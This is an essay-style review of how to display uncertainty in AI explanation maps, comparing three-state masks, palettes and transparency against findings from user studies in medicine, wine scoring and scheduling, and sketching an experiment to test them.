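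One participant used the uncertainty interval to defend what she already believed. She expected a low vinegar taint to count in the wine's favour, but the system gave it a contribution of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 1.0. She concluded that the true contribution could be positive and raised her score by one point, although the interval also allowed an equally large negative value. Someone convinced that a shadow on an image is a tumour could read a wide interval in the same way. A three-state mask leaves less room for this, because it marks a region as neutral without showing a range of values to choose from.

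In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of answers from a language model, some participants used word-level uncertainty as a hint about what to check, while others complained that they didn't know where the values came from. The hospital staff in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) broadly understood a forecast's uncertainty but questioned what to do with it. Nine wanted an explanation, for example of why the system could predict absences precisely on some days but not on others.

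Ranges can also make people rely on a system more. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested explanations of how an input would have to change for the prediction to change. Explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features. These ranges describe changes to the input, not errors in the explanation, so the result is only indirect evidence about showing intervals on a map.

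### Hiding what is uncertain

In the wine experiment, reducing the uncertain contributions worked better than showing their uncertainty. It increased trust, confidence and the quality of decisions. The method is a version of LIME that penalises reliance on noisy measurements. In one example, alcohol's contribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3 and vinegar taint's shrank from −1.2 to −0.5, while the contribution of sulphites, a more precise measurement, rose from +0.9 to +1.4.

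Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to masks. First, every prediction was on the correct side of the pass mark, so any display that made people trust the system more would also tend to improve their decisions. The experiment therefore can't show whether hiding uncertainty would lead people to accept wrong predictions. Second, reducing the contributions also changed the total score on the screen. Three of the interviewed participants raised their own estimates because the new total was further above the pass mark, so some of the improvement could have come from the total rather than the bars.

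To hide uncertainty, a three-state mask blanks the uncertain region and leaves the other labels alone, whereas the wine display moved some of the credit to other measurements. In simulations, moving the credit made the explanations match the system better when measurements were noisy, but on an image it could mislead. If a snout's score is unstable because networks differ, moving its credit to the ears would make the ears look more important than they are to any of the networks.

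The main risk of hiding uncertain contributions is that people may conclude the features behind them don't matter. In the interviews, after the display had reduced these contributions, one participant concluded that alcohol and vinegar taint "won't affect the wine quality", although the prediction model was unchanged and still used both measurements. Another participant was puzzled because alcohol's contribution had gone from −6.1 to −0.1 even though the reading was far from that of a good wine. A grey snout on a mask could lead people to the same mistake. The wine display let people switch back to the original bars, but a printed mask gives them no way to check.

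In one experiment described by Chiaburu and colleagues, people made more errors recognising digits when researchers masked the pixels with low uncertainty. This suggests that these pixels contain much of what people need, which would support keeping them. But the researchers deliberately damaged the images, and recognising a digit is a different task from understanding why a classifier chose it.

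### The closest design to a three-state mask

In the last condition of the study by Rezaeian and colleagues, the display resembled a three-state mask. The system marked areas of the ultrasound image where it had high or low confidence in the location of a tumour, and left the rest unmarked. The marks came from a separate network that outlines suspicious tissue. They showed where the tumour might be, not which tissue raised or lowered the score for "malignant", and the display had no negative state.

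Compared with showing only a diagnosis, marking the tumour's location without confidence levels raised clinicians' stress by 0.39 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.015). Marking it with two confidence levels raised stress by 0.21 points, which was not statistically significant. Mental demand didn't change significantly with either type of marking. All clinicians went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or fatigue could explain the differences. The analysis of correct diagnoses groups the images by the system's confidence instead of by display, so it doesn't show whether the marks helped clinicians find tumours.

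### Five ways to draw the same regions

Suppose that three regions have these scores in bits, and that the smallest effect that matters is 0.5. A map could use red for positive scores, blue for negative ones and white for zero:

| Display | 2.0 (1.0 to 3.0) | 1.2 (−0.8 to 3.2) | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score map and a second map of the spread | red, medium spread | light red, high spread | nearly white, low spread |
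| Transparency | fairly solid red | faint red | solid white |
| Two-dimensional colour scale | strong red | greyish red | clear white |
| Value-suppressing palette | red | grey | white |
| Three flat colours | red | grey | grey |

**A second map** keeps all the information. One map shows the size of each score and the other shows its reliability, but the viewer has to match positions between them. That is easy for a large tumour and hard for many small patches. A viewer in a hurry can also ignore the second map.

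**Transparency** needs only one picture and makes unreliable regions fade into the photograph. But half-transparent red looks pink over white fur and dark red over black fur, so two regions with the same score and reliability can look different. If opacity stands for certainty alone, regions that certainly have no effect become solid white blocks that cover the photograph. Making weak scores transparent too avoids this, but then uncertain and negligible regions both disappear.

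A two-dimensional colour scale shows the score with one property of the colour, such as hue, and the uncertainty with another, such as greyness. In principle this separates all three regions, but viewers have to tell a pale red ("weak but certain") from a dull red ("strong but uncertain") and look both up in a square legend.

**Value-suppressing palettes**, which Correll, Moritz and Heer proposed in 2018, use fewer colours as uncertainty grows. A palette for attribution scores might have seven colours where the standard deviation is below 0.25 bits, three where it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and a single grey above that. In tests that did not involve attribution maps, online workers gave uncertainty more weight in their decisions with these palettes than with ordinary two-dimensional scales.

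These palettes can hide a region whose sign is certain. A region with a score of 6 bits and a standard deviation of 1.0 has an interval from 4 to 8, so it is labelled certain-positive. The example palette would colour it grey because it uses only the standard deviation. A mask's palette should depend on how clearly the interval excludes negligible values.

Three flat colours are the easiest to name and count, and they make the sign of each region obvious. But they hide the size of every score, so a region with 0.6 bits looks the same as one with 6. If there is only one grey, uncertain regions also look the same as negligible ones. People can still learn from flat regions, as in SCOUT's experiment with the two warblers.

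Flat colours also create edges. If the intervals of two neighbouring patches start at 0.51 and 0.49 bits, the first is red and the second is grey, although their scores are almost the same. A viewer may mistake the border for the outline of an organ or a tumour, even though a small change in the cut-off would move it. Using image segments instead of square patches makes the borders follow real contours, which can make an arbitrary border look even more convincing. Thin outlines with a narrow band for borderline regions would be less misleading, but would add another category to the legend.

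About one man in twelve and one woman in two hundred of European descent have trouble telling red from green. Red and blue are safer, but similarly dark shades can look the same in a black-and-white printout, and both colours can be hard to see on tissue samples stained pink and purple. Plus and minus signs, or stripes in different directions, work without colour. Fading or greying the colours to show uncertainty is riskier, because it makes them even harder for some viewers to tell apart.

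Viewers also need a legend they can understand. In a pilot for the wine experiment, many online workers failed comprehension tests on plots showing the full distribution of each contribution, so Wang, Zhang and Lim replaced the plots with plus-or-minus numbers. The seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, also had trouble, complaining about broad highlights and misaligned colour scales. Five of them fully distrusted the system and the other two leaned towards distrust.

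### Objections and replies

The usual argument for showing uncertainty is that people otherwise rely on a classifier too much. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* and found that half trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation they tested. But showing uncertainty can also make people more cautious about everything. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate. A mask might avoid this because it casts doubt only on particular regions, but decisions did not improve in the wine experiment, which also showed uncertainty part by part.

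How much people say they trust an AI is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites evidence that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. A lower trust rating for a mask with many grey regions would therefore not show that the mask prevents mistakes.

Showing uncertainty can also give people more work. Chiaburu and colleagues warn of "paralysis by analysis", and one participant in the wine interviews preferred not to see the uncertainties because there was too much information. A tool could instead show the simple mask first and the intervals on request. Shitole and colleagues' results give this some support. People who could click on a picture in their graph to highlight the relevant parts were faster and got more answers right than a group without this feature. For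 a mask, clicking on a grey region could show its interval and the reason for its label.

A grey region can look unimportant, as the reduced bars did to the wine inspector. Separate patterns for "no effect" and "unstable" would address this, though each extra pattern could make the mask harder to read. Two patterns may be enough for most purposes, because the most harmful confusion is between a region that certainly doesn't matter and one that might matter a lot.

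Some people will understand the uncertainty and still not know what to do about it, like the staff in the scheduling study. A mask that gives the reason for each neutral label is more useful here than a plain confidence score, because the reason suggests a next step, such as running more computation or using smaller regions. Those steps are for whoever runs the classifier, though, and a doctor with a patient in the room may only need to know that the explanation isn't settled. The 131 medical students in *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found AI tools more usable with explanations and uncertainty, but they needed both to be expressed in clinical terms.

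The most serious objection is that intervals and labels can make a poor explanation look rigorous. Explanations can already raise people's confidence without improving their answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 per cent of the questions correctly alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, yet their confidence rose significantly after the explanation. Judging from the published statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm to accuracy.

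The blood-cell study shows how this can happen with uncertainty. After the experts had judged each prediction, Wang, Duell and colleagues showed them which parts of the image contributed to the model's uncertainty. The experts' confidence mostly moved in the right direction. But it increased in 4 of the 15 responses to wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores. In all four, the experts said the highlighted regions matched their own doubts. The model's reasoning seemed to match theirs, so they trusted its wrong answer more.

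Labelling a region "certain-positive" is a stronger claim than colouring it brightly, and most viewers will not ask whether "certain" covers retrained networks or only repeated runs of one network. A map with smooth colours and fine detail but no intervals can look just as authoritative, and it gives viewers even less reason to doubt it. Printing the error level and the source of the intervals next to the mask would help specialists. Other viewers would be less likely to misread a plainer label, such as "raised the score in at least 95 of 100 networks", but using that label requires training 100 networks.

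One experiment could test most of these replies. Researchers could add symbols with known effects on a classifier to a set of pictures, so that every region has a correct label. They would show the same pictures to four groups, each with a different explanation: a signed map, a map with intervals, a three-state mask, or a mask with separate patterns for each reason. Participants would predict whether covering a region raises the class score, lowers it or leaves it nearly unchanged. They would also decide whether to accept the classifier's answer, which should be wrong for some of the pictures.

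Such an experiment could be small. In Shitole and colleagues' study, scores in the groups with single maps had a standard deviation of just over one question in ten. With a similar spread, about 23 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one correct answer in ten between two displays. Comparing all four groups with each other, or detecting smaller differences, would require more people.
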